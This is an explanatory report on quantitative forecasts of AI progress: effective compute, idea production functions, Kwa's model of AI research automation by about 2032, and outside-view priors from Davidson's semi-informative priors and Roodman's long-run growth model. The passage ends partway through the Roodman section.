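# Quantitative models of AI acceleration over the next 10 to 30 years

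## What a model of AI acceleration predicts

A quantitative model of AI acceleration is a set of equations that turns assumptions about research, computing power and investment into a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Since about 2020, economists and forecasters have built a fair number of these models to estimate whether AI progress will continue at its present rate, slow down, or speed up over the next 10 to 30 years.

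The idea that AI progress might speed up is much older than the models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that certainty. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something that clever machines cannot supply, such as chips for experiments, progress could just as well slow down. The models use equations because the outcome depends on the relative sizes of these effects, which are hard to compare in words.

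### Level, growth rate and acceleration

Arguments about AI progress often run together a level, a growth rate and an acceleration. The level is how capable AI is at a given date. The growth rate is the factor by which that level rises in a year, and acceleration is a rise in the growth rate itself. Suppose an index of capability stands at 100 and doubles in its first year. It might then go on in any of these ways:

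| Path | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth factor each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 |
| Steady | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Accelerating | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,250 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 |

The steady path grows very fast but does not accelerate. The paths are indistinguishable after one year. After two years the highest is still less than twice the lowest, but by year four the gap is more than tenfold. Doubling every year multiplies the index by about a thousand in ten years and about a billion in thirty, so over thirty years a modest error in the growth rate matters far more than an error in the estimate of where AI stands today.

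### Effective compute

The level of AI capability is usually measured in effective compute. Developers improve AI partly by using more computing power for training and partly by finding methods that get the same result with less. Software efficiency, written S, is the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given capability since a reference date.

Chess programs show S on a small scale. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tracks the open-source engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, as later versions reached the same playing strength with less computation. Most of the gain came in small steps, with one jump in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold drop by 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

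Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a new model uses twice the training compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. In a 2025 survey of forecasters, METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined the increase more precisely. It is the factor by which developers would have had to raise compute to match the newer model using the older algorithms, if they had about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

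Judging whether one model "matches" another is hard when the two are very different. Earlier work often compared how well models predict text, but this misses gains from later stages of training, such as those used to produce reasoning models. METR resorted to imagining a panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value.

Multiplying the two factors also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which may be false. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated algorithmic progress at 1.5x a year for small training runs and 2.5x for the largest. In the extreme case, a new algorithm helps only once there is enough training compute to exploit it, and capability stalls when compute stops growing, however good the software. This dependence on scale makes little difference over one or two years of rapid chip growth, but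 it could change a thirty-year forecast.

### The idea production function

Most of the models explain the growth of S with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for research in general:

dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency improves. R is research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues assemble from human researchers, AI systems doing research, and experiment compute, the computing power that goes into research runs. (Erdil and colleagues write A and I for S and R, and put a constant in front; a suitable choice of units removes it.)

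The exponent λ describes how progress increases with effort at a given time. With λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas get to find as S rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the growth rate, R^λ / S^β. If β is above zero and research effort stays fixed, the growth rate falls as S rises. With β = 0.5, it halves each time S quadruples. Keeping the growth rate steady then takes ever more research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in 2020 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

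The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When effort grows steadily, r is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If λ and β are both 0.5, r is 1. In that case, if a field triples its research effort every year, its software efficiency will eventually triple every year too, but only for as long as the effort keeps tripling.

The equation so far could also describe progress in chess engines or wheat yields. AI differs because it can do the research that improves it. A higher S makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to R, and a larger R raises S again. In the simplest case, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, this loop speeds up by itself only if r is greater than one.

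### From equations to a forecast

Nobody knows λ, β or the future supply of chips precisely, so a modeller gives each uncertain input a prior, which is a probability distribution chosen before seeing the specific evidence. When data are scarce, as they usually are in AI, Erdil and colleagues recommend starting from priors and updating them with the available data. With less data, the result stays closer to the prior.

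Monte Carlo simulation turns these distributions into a forecast. A computer draws a random value for each input, runs the equations forward, records the result, and repeats this many times. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings of some index to reach a milestone, and the doubling time is equally likely to be 4, 7 or 12 months. In each run, AI reaches the milestone after 3.3, 5.8 or 10 years, so the forecast is a two-in-three chance of reaching it within six years.

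Real models sample many inputs at once, and the modeller must also decide which of them are correlated. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, correlates how quickly AI improves at coding with how quickly it improves at choosing experiments, so runs with fast progress in one tend to have fast progress in the other.

The spread of dates across a model's simulations reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not mistakes in the equations, which every run shares. AI Futures Project runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, and concedes that the longer a simulation runs, the more likely reality is to depart dramatically from it. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted already.

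For that reason, the project's forecasters publish their overall judgement beside the model's output. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding, while Lifland's own median was mid 2032. He added the time mainly to allow for undiscovered flaws in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model does not cover. His 90th percentile moved much further, from 2062 to 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides.

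The case for explicit models is that they state the sort of assumptions that other forecasts make implicitly. A reader who thinks ideas get harder to find more quickly can raise β and see how the forecast changes. Writing out the equations also exposes assumptions that the modellers did not mean to make. AI Futures Project's earlier model, from April 2025, implied that permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, which is equivalent to setting β to zero in the notation above. The forecasters had not realised they were assuming this. Their median forecast for full coding automation then moved three to five years later, mostly because they corrected this assumption and made other changes to how the model treats automated research.

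The same episode also supports the critics. With its inputs at their medians, the old model predicted superhuman coding in January 2027. That date looks as precise as a measurement, but a correction to the equations shifted it by years. The project says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Erdil and colleagues identify a deeper problem in deciding what counts as research effort. For chess engines, it could mean the work of the few people who work on the best ones or of everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, so it gives a lower r for the same record of progress. They report that often no measure of effort explains the record significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" on how much a more capable AI adds to research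 effort, and their conclusion depends on that number. These objections don't favour unaided intuition, which has to guess at the same things, but they do suggest that a model is more trustworthy for finding out which guesses matter than for predicting a date.

### The present pace

Much of the evidence on current progress comes from two measures. The first is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually half, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. After revising its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) put the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. The old tasks had given 165 days for the same AI systems. The doubling time fell because the revision lowered METR's estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

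*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, finds that growth in the series really did accelerate, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If so, the acceleration was a one-off boost from expanding a new kind of training, and a thirty-year model should not extrapolate the faster pace.

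The time horizon estimates behind these growth rates are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year; seven weeks later she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The growth rate is unaffected if an error inflates every horizon by the same factor, but an error that grows with task length would distort it. ErnestScribbler could not test one obvious possible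 source of such an error, that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope equivalent to about 4.5 points per doubling of compute. A straight line on the index over time therefore means that effective compute is growing exponentially, and acceleration would appear as an upward bend.

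METR reported such a bend at one company in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far above 1.9, but labour is only one input to research, and self-reports tend to be too high.

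The case for the bend depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single step up and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

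AI agents complete fewer tasks in everyday research work than their benchmark results imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. A system with a 12-hour horizon should complete well over half of such tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He argues that forecasts built on them overstate both present ability and future growth. The OpenAI data support his claim about present ability. His claim about growth relies on a comparison from June to October at an 80 per cent success rate, whereas OpenAI's estimate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October.

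## A complete model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, shares some of this doubt about forecasting from benchmark trends. In February 2026 METR published his *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development. The model does not use time horizons. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it, simplifying the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, to one with eight. One parameter in the larger model sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate that parameter precisely.

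### The two equations

The first equation gives the speed at which software efficiency improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

This is Jones's idea production function, with dS/dt written as S′ and research effort written out in full. L is the labour of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the automation fraction, the share of research tasks that AI can do without people.

Automation enters through the term L / (1 − f). Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't yet do. Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves evenly among ten tasks. If AI takes over five, each of the other five gets twenty people instead of ten. Research needs all ten tasks, and AI finishes its five quickly, so the effective supply of labour doubles.

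The same relation appears in computing as Amdahl's law. If a machine makes a share f of a job almost instantaneous and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 50 per cent of the work gives a speed-up of 2x, 90 per cent gives 10x and 99 per cent gives 100x, so most of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks.

The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra compute raise research output. Economists call a formula that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results a Cobb-Douglas production function. In a later note on productivity at the AI company Anthropic, Kwa (2026) uses the same form for a single researcher. If she spends half her time coding, and AI raises her output of code eightfold while the rest of her work stays the same, her research output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83 times. In the model of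 AI research, the middle of Kwa's ranges gives an α of about 0.21 and a ζ of about 0.69. Doubling the labour then raises research output by 16 per cent, and doubling the compute raises it by 61 per cent.

A low α reflects the difficulty of getting many people, or many copies of an AI, to work usefully at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a reason to doubt that α will stay constant. Historically, research labour grew slowly enough for organisations to learn how to divide up the work, but automation could add labour much faster.

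The second equation links automation to capability:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v · (log CS − log E)))

CS is effective compute, meaning compute times software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped logistic curve that approaches 100 per cent without reaching it, and v sets the curve's steepness. Each time effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), the share moves one step up the curve, which statisticians call a logit. Starting from 50 per cent, successive steps take it to 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99.3 per cent.

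Kwa chose the logistic because it is the simplest curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It also matches his intuition that, once AI does more than half the work, each further gain in capability will automate a constant share of the remaining work.

The feedback from better software to faster research therefore runs through f: as f rises, people can concentrate on fewer tasks.

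### The inputs

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Automation fraction f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the two exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
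| Compute, C | grows 2.6x a year until 2029; growth then falls from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa describes these as "basically educated guesses", which he took from other models and from asking around. The simulation draws each uncertain input independently from a triangular distribution, which rises linearly from zero at the low end of the range to a peak, then falls linearly to zero at the high end.

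Researchers could hope to measure the starting value of f, and Kwa suggests using randomised trials, transcripts of AI agents at work, and surveys of laboratory staff. Trials have become harder to run. METR (2026) pays open-source developers $50 an hour to do half their tasks without AI, but a growing share of developers say they wouldn't want to work that way. Of those it surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial misses tasks on which AI probably helps most. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read transcripts and estimated how long a person would have needed for the same work. On a sample of 34, its estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of human estimates.

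Kwa's note on Anthropic offers a fourth way to estimate f. The company reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone had made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. That would put f at 60 per cent by Amdahl's law, a little above the roughly 50 per cent that the middle values of his February inputs give for mid-2026. The inference is weaker if AI writes longer code for the same function, or if staff now write code they would not have bothered with before.

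The forecast is much less sensitive to an error in f than to an error in the slope of the curve. The distance from 25 to 50 per cent is 1.1 logits, which AI covers in a little over a year at the model's present pace, but the slope affects the curve's whole rise.

### One path by hand

Simple arithmetic gets close to the forecast. The calculation below uses Kwa's inputs but is not his. If software efficiency grows 5x a year and compute 2.6x, effective compute grows 13x a year. The natural logarithm of 13 is 2.56, so AI gains 2.56 × v logits a year. Going from 40 per cent automation to 99 per cent takes 5.0 logits.

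| 1/v | Growth in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% | Growth to go from 40% to 99% | Years at 13x a year | Date of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5x | 1,800x | 2.9 | end of 2028 |
| 3 | 20x | 3.3 million x | 5.8 | late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 67x | 1.3 billion x | 8.2 | early 2034 |

These dates leave out the feedback from automation to software progress, which would make them earlier, and the slowdown in compute and staff growth after 2029, which would make them later.

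The slowdown is the larger effect. Research effort has to grow by 5^0.65, or 2.8-fold, every year to hold software growth at 5x a year with β at 0.65, the middle of its range. At the start it grows only about 2.4-fold, the product of 1.9-fold from compute, 1.16-fold from hiring and 1.07-fold from automation. Software progress therefore slows slightly even before 2029, and more afterwards. Stepping both equations forward a year at a time, with every input at its midpoint, gives software growth of a little under 3x a year by 2031 and 99 per cent automation around the end of 2032.

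### What the simulation gives

Kwa's full simulation gives a similar result, with a median date of 2032 for 99 per cent automation (late 2032 in his summary, mid-2032 in his list of findings). In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Software efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million according to the summary, or up to 100 million according to the findings. Kwa considers this "clearly transformative", even though AI in the model never takes over all of the research.

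None of it requires self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues test for such acceleration by multiplying the elasticities around each feedback loop. In this model, with people and chips held fixed, a 1 per cent rise in S adds f·v per cent to effective labour and so α·f·v per cent to research effort, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas takes away β per cent. Software growth speeds up on its own only if α·f·v is larger than β. Within Kwa's ranges, α·f·v is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the loop always fades unless outside inputs keep growing.

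Most of the growth in research output comes from chips. With midpoint inputs, compute grows almost a thousandfold between 2026 and 2035, which multiplies research output by about 110. Automation multiplies it by three, and hiring by less than two. The forecast is therefore a steady build-up of computing power with a modest boost from automation, rather than a runaway loop of AI improving AI.

Kwa also varied each input in turn while drawing the others at random. A high β and a high 1/v delay 99 per cent automation the most, and the other inputs have modest effects. With β at 0.9 the median date is still only 2034, but with 1/v above 3.6 it is 2036. Labour's share of the exponents matters less than economists might expect, because compute and effective labour are both growing fast, so shifting weight from one to the other changes little.

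### Which assumptions are cautious

Kwa's first version lists three assumptions as deliberately conservative. The first is that software efficiency starts out growing at 5x a year, whereas the larger AI Futures Model allows time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The second is that AI never automates all of the research, whereas in the AI Futures Model it eventually automates all coding. The third is that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, so plentiful AI coding never makes up for a shortage of people to plan experiments. METR's revised version, from a day later, lists only the last two as conservative.

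Anthropic's data suggest that ruling out substitution is cautious. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instantaneous coding could at most double the number of projects, so the amount of code could not rise eightfold. Kwa concludes that coding and other research work can replace each other to some degree, though the same doubts remain about how much of the new code is useful.

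Kwa says that his assumption of a Cobb-Douglas form for labour and compute shortens his timelines. Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Many economists prefer a form with a parameter ρ. A ρ of zero gives Cobb-Douglas, and negative values mean that each input limits the usefulness of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if ρ is −0.2 and compute is fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by only about 30 times. The AI Futures Model has a median ρ of −0.15.

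Kwa replies that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, so the choice of functional form matters little. A rough check supports him. Going from 40 to 99 per cent automation multiplies effective labour by 60. This raises research output 2.6-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.0-fold with a ρ of −0.2, if compute is fixed and labour's share is at the middle of his range. He also argues, more speculatively, that unlimited labour could in principle do training runs by hand and need no chips for experiments.

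The model also assumes that once AI can do a task, the task takes no time and uses none of the compute available for experiments. This assumption looks generous too, though Kwa doesn't count it as such, because in practice AI systems doing research run on the same chips as the experiments they design.

### Superhuman researchers before 2036

Kwa concludes from this model and similar variants that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. He uses "a wall" to mean something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, no breakthroughs in design, and no new way for companies to turn spending into better performance.

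His model doesn't include superhuman researchers. It has no separate variable for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and its AI never does all of the work. An AI that handles 99 per cent of tasks might still depend on people for the judgements that matter most. His range for 1/v also includes values, between 3.6 and 4.2, that by themselves push the median past the deadline, to 2036 or later.

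The exception for a wall also covers some fairly ordinary futures, including one in which OpenAI's compute grows as the company itself projects. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies that projection to a model that links algorithmic progress to growth in compute. Under these assumptions, AI reaches one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend would suggest.

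Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* presents the opposing view. Extrapolating AI's economic impact gives about a decade until AI can do all remote work, but the paper expects the trend to slow before then. It also rejects the idea that AI could suddenly accelerate by improving its own software, because progress would be limited by the compute available for experiments and by real-world data. Kwa's forecast doesn't require a sudden acceleration, but the objection about data still applies because Kwa's equations don't include data. If automating the later tasks requires records of how people do them, chips and better algorithms won't be enough.

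In a reply posted as basil.halperin, Basil Halperin, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, described rerunning the model. He replaced Cobb-Douglas with a form that allows bottlenecks, expecting a large change, but the date moved by perhaps two years. He then removed software progress, and the model still reached 99 per cent automation by 2045. Compute alone grows roughly 250,000-fold by then, which is enough to produce the whole rise in automation if 1/v is about 2.4. Halperin concluded that the assumed growth in compute and the shape of the automation curve drive much of the result, and that he had no way to judge whether the shape was plausible.

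Kwa agreed that the shape is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. Existing evidence covers only part of the lower half of the curve, which is too little to test the model on past data. Everything above about 60 per cent is extrapolation. The curve might be half as steep above 90 per cent if the last tasks need taste, long experience, or data that nobody has recorded. With the other inputs at their midpoints, 99 per cent automation would then arrive in about 2037 instead of around the end of 2032. The claim about 2036 would no longer hold after this mild change to one assumption, even with no hard limit on progress and no deliberate slowdown.

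The date could also move for reasons other than a flatter or steeper curve, and forecasters who know the model give a wider range of dates than its simulations do. One of the AI Futures modellers called it implausibly confident in 99 per cent automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his own overall view was less certain than the model. The uncertainty also extends to earlier dates. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 per cent. Only the fastest of Kwa's paths reaches even 99 per cent automation by then.

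## Priors taken from the history of technology and growth

Kwa's date for 99 per cent automation depends on a curve whose upper half nobody has observed. Forecasters can avoid drawing such a curve by setting aside what they know about how AI works and looking at how similar past efforts turned out. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this "outside view" as a check on forecasts built from the details of a case. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, have applied it to questions about AI. Tom Davidson treated AGI like other ambitious research projects, and David Roodman looked for a pattern in twelve thousand years of economic growth.

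### Laplace's rule

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns how many people and how much computing power went into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by some later date. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

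The rule of succession is the classic tool for such problems. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to find the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

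If each year of AI research is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the year after 64 failures, and about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 per cent chance of AGI in their first year and 91 per cent within ten. Monthly trials raise the ten-year figure to 99 per cent, and two-year trials lower it to 83 per cent, because the rule gives the first trial even odds however long it lasts. Davidson argues that the same error affects the later figures. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived before. The rule doesn't account for the fact that ambitious projects usually take a long time, which anyone could have known in 1956.

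### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research. The start date, usually 1956, is when failures begin to count. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, which Laplace fixed at one half. The number of virtual successes, which are imaginary successes assumed before the count begins, determines how quickly the estimated chance of success falls as failures accumulate.

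If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). For example, a hundred failures reduce a starting chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 if v is 1, to 1 in 110 if v is 10, and to 1 in 1,100 if v is 0.1. A high v suits someone who is already confident about how hard the task is, so failures should change their estimate little. Davidson finds the updates most reasonable when v is between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

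The first-trial probability matters most. He chooses it using four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence | First-trial probability, for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
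| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high value would imply implausibly many breakthroughs each decade | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history, with more weight on years of fast technological progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About one open conjecture in 170 solved each year | About 1/170 |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant, since proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. He thinks the first class is the most relevant, though his list contains only projects that succeeded. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The central value implies a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years of research.

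### A worked example

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 65 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/365. The chance of failure is therefore 364/365 in 2021, 365/366 in 2022, and so on up to 379/380 in 2036. Multiplying these sixteen fractions gives 364/380, because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 364/380, or 4.2 per cent.

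Sixty-five years of failure to build AGI lowered the annual chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/365. Davidson concludes that this record cannot by itself justify a probability much below 5 per cent for AGI by 2036, although people sometimes cite it as proof that AGI must be far off. Anyone who gives a lower figure must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

Starting the count earlier lowers the probability much less if each year counts in proportion to economic growth than if all years count equally. One could start the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting those years equally would add almost seven thousand failures and cut the probability to 0.2 per cent. Weighting them by growth reflects how little technological progress took place in most of them. The whole period before 1956 then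 amounts to about 220 trials, and the probability is 2.7 per cent.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when a field is expanding quickly, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years so far. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as under the calendar-year definition. For AI he assumes growth of 11 per cent a year, based on the number of published papers.

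A year of 11 per cent growth contains about two and a half times as many of these 1 per cent steps as a year of 4.3 per cent growth. The 65 years to 2020 therefore count as 161 years of research at the slower rate, and the next sixteen count as 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 161 + 40), or 8 per cent. The extra past failures lower the chance of success on each future trial, but the extra future trials outweigh this effect.

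The third definition is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. To compare this with research effort, Davidson uses an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The cumulative number of researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats five doublings of compute as equivalent to about one doubling of research. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 7 per cent if the largest training run costs $100 million by that date and 13 per cent if it costs $100 billion. His central estimate for this definition is 15 per cent, higher than both, because he also averages in variants that use the brain's computing power as a yardstick, some of which start counting failures much later.

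For his overall forecast, Davidson gives each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30 per cent and leaves 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights to reduce the influence of any version that had put a high probability on AGI before 2020. The resulting probability of AGI is about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Less generous inputs give 1 per cent by 2036 and 5 per cent by 2100, while more generous inputs give 18 and 35 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, the central distribution reaches 10 per cent in about 2044 and 50 per cent only after 2100.

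### The same calculation from the end of 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 71 failed years. The table below repeats the simple calculation with calendar years as trials and one virtual success. The last two columns were calculated for this report using Davidson's formula.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | By 2056, seen from the end of 2026 |
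|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 29% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

With a first-year chance of 1/300, the annual chance of AGI has fallen only slightly, from 1/365 to 1/371. The probability of AGI by 2036 has fallen mainly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. Counting researcher-years instead, with the number of researchers still growing at 11 per cent a year, gives 5 per cent by 2036 and 13.5 per cent by 2056. Davidson calculated a similar fall in the 2036 probability for his full mixture of definitions, from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent if there was no AGI by the end of 2025.

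After 71 failures, the median wait in the row for 1/300 is a further 370 years. AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has would give 71 years. Davidson criticises this kind of reasoning because it is Laplace's rule in another form. If a building has stood for a month, nobody should expect it to fall in another month, since most buildings last much longer. The rule of thumb works only for something that has already lasted far longer than anyone first expected.

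### Weak points of the method

The notion of a first trial is artificial. The formula gives 1956 a higher chance of AGI than any later year, although nobody could have built AGI then. Davidson responds by basing the first-trial probability on a longer period, such as the first hundred years, so that the forecast doesn't depend on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He also tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The annual chance then starts near zero, climbs for some decades and slowly declines, as one would expect of a hard project. With the chance for the first hundred years held at about 25 per cent, the probability for 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. The change is small because this version doesn't include information about how many of the achievements researchers have already made.

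The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, and he concedes that a reasonable person could pick a first-trial probability three times higher or lower than his. That change alone would move the 4.2 per cent estimate to between 1.6 and 8.9 per cent. Davidson proposed a good test of the method, which is to check whether it would have given sensible probabilities for the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most. He did not carry it out, so nobody knows whether events given 8 per cent by this method happen about 8 per cent of the time.

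### Twelve thousand years of economic growth

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used the history of the whole world economy as the reference class. He fitted an equation to estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In this equation, the economy's growth rate rises with its size. Apart from a small constant rate of decay and random shocks, a 1 per cent rise in output raises the growth rate by about 0.55 per cent of its current value.

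Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. If this pattern continued, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would occur before about 2060. Exponential growth, however fast, never does this because its doubling time is constant.

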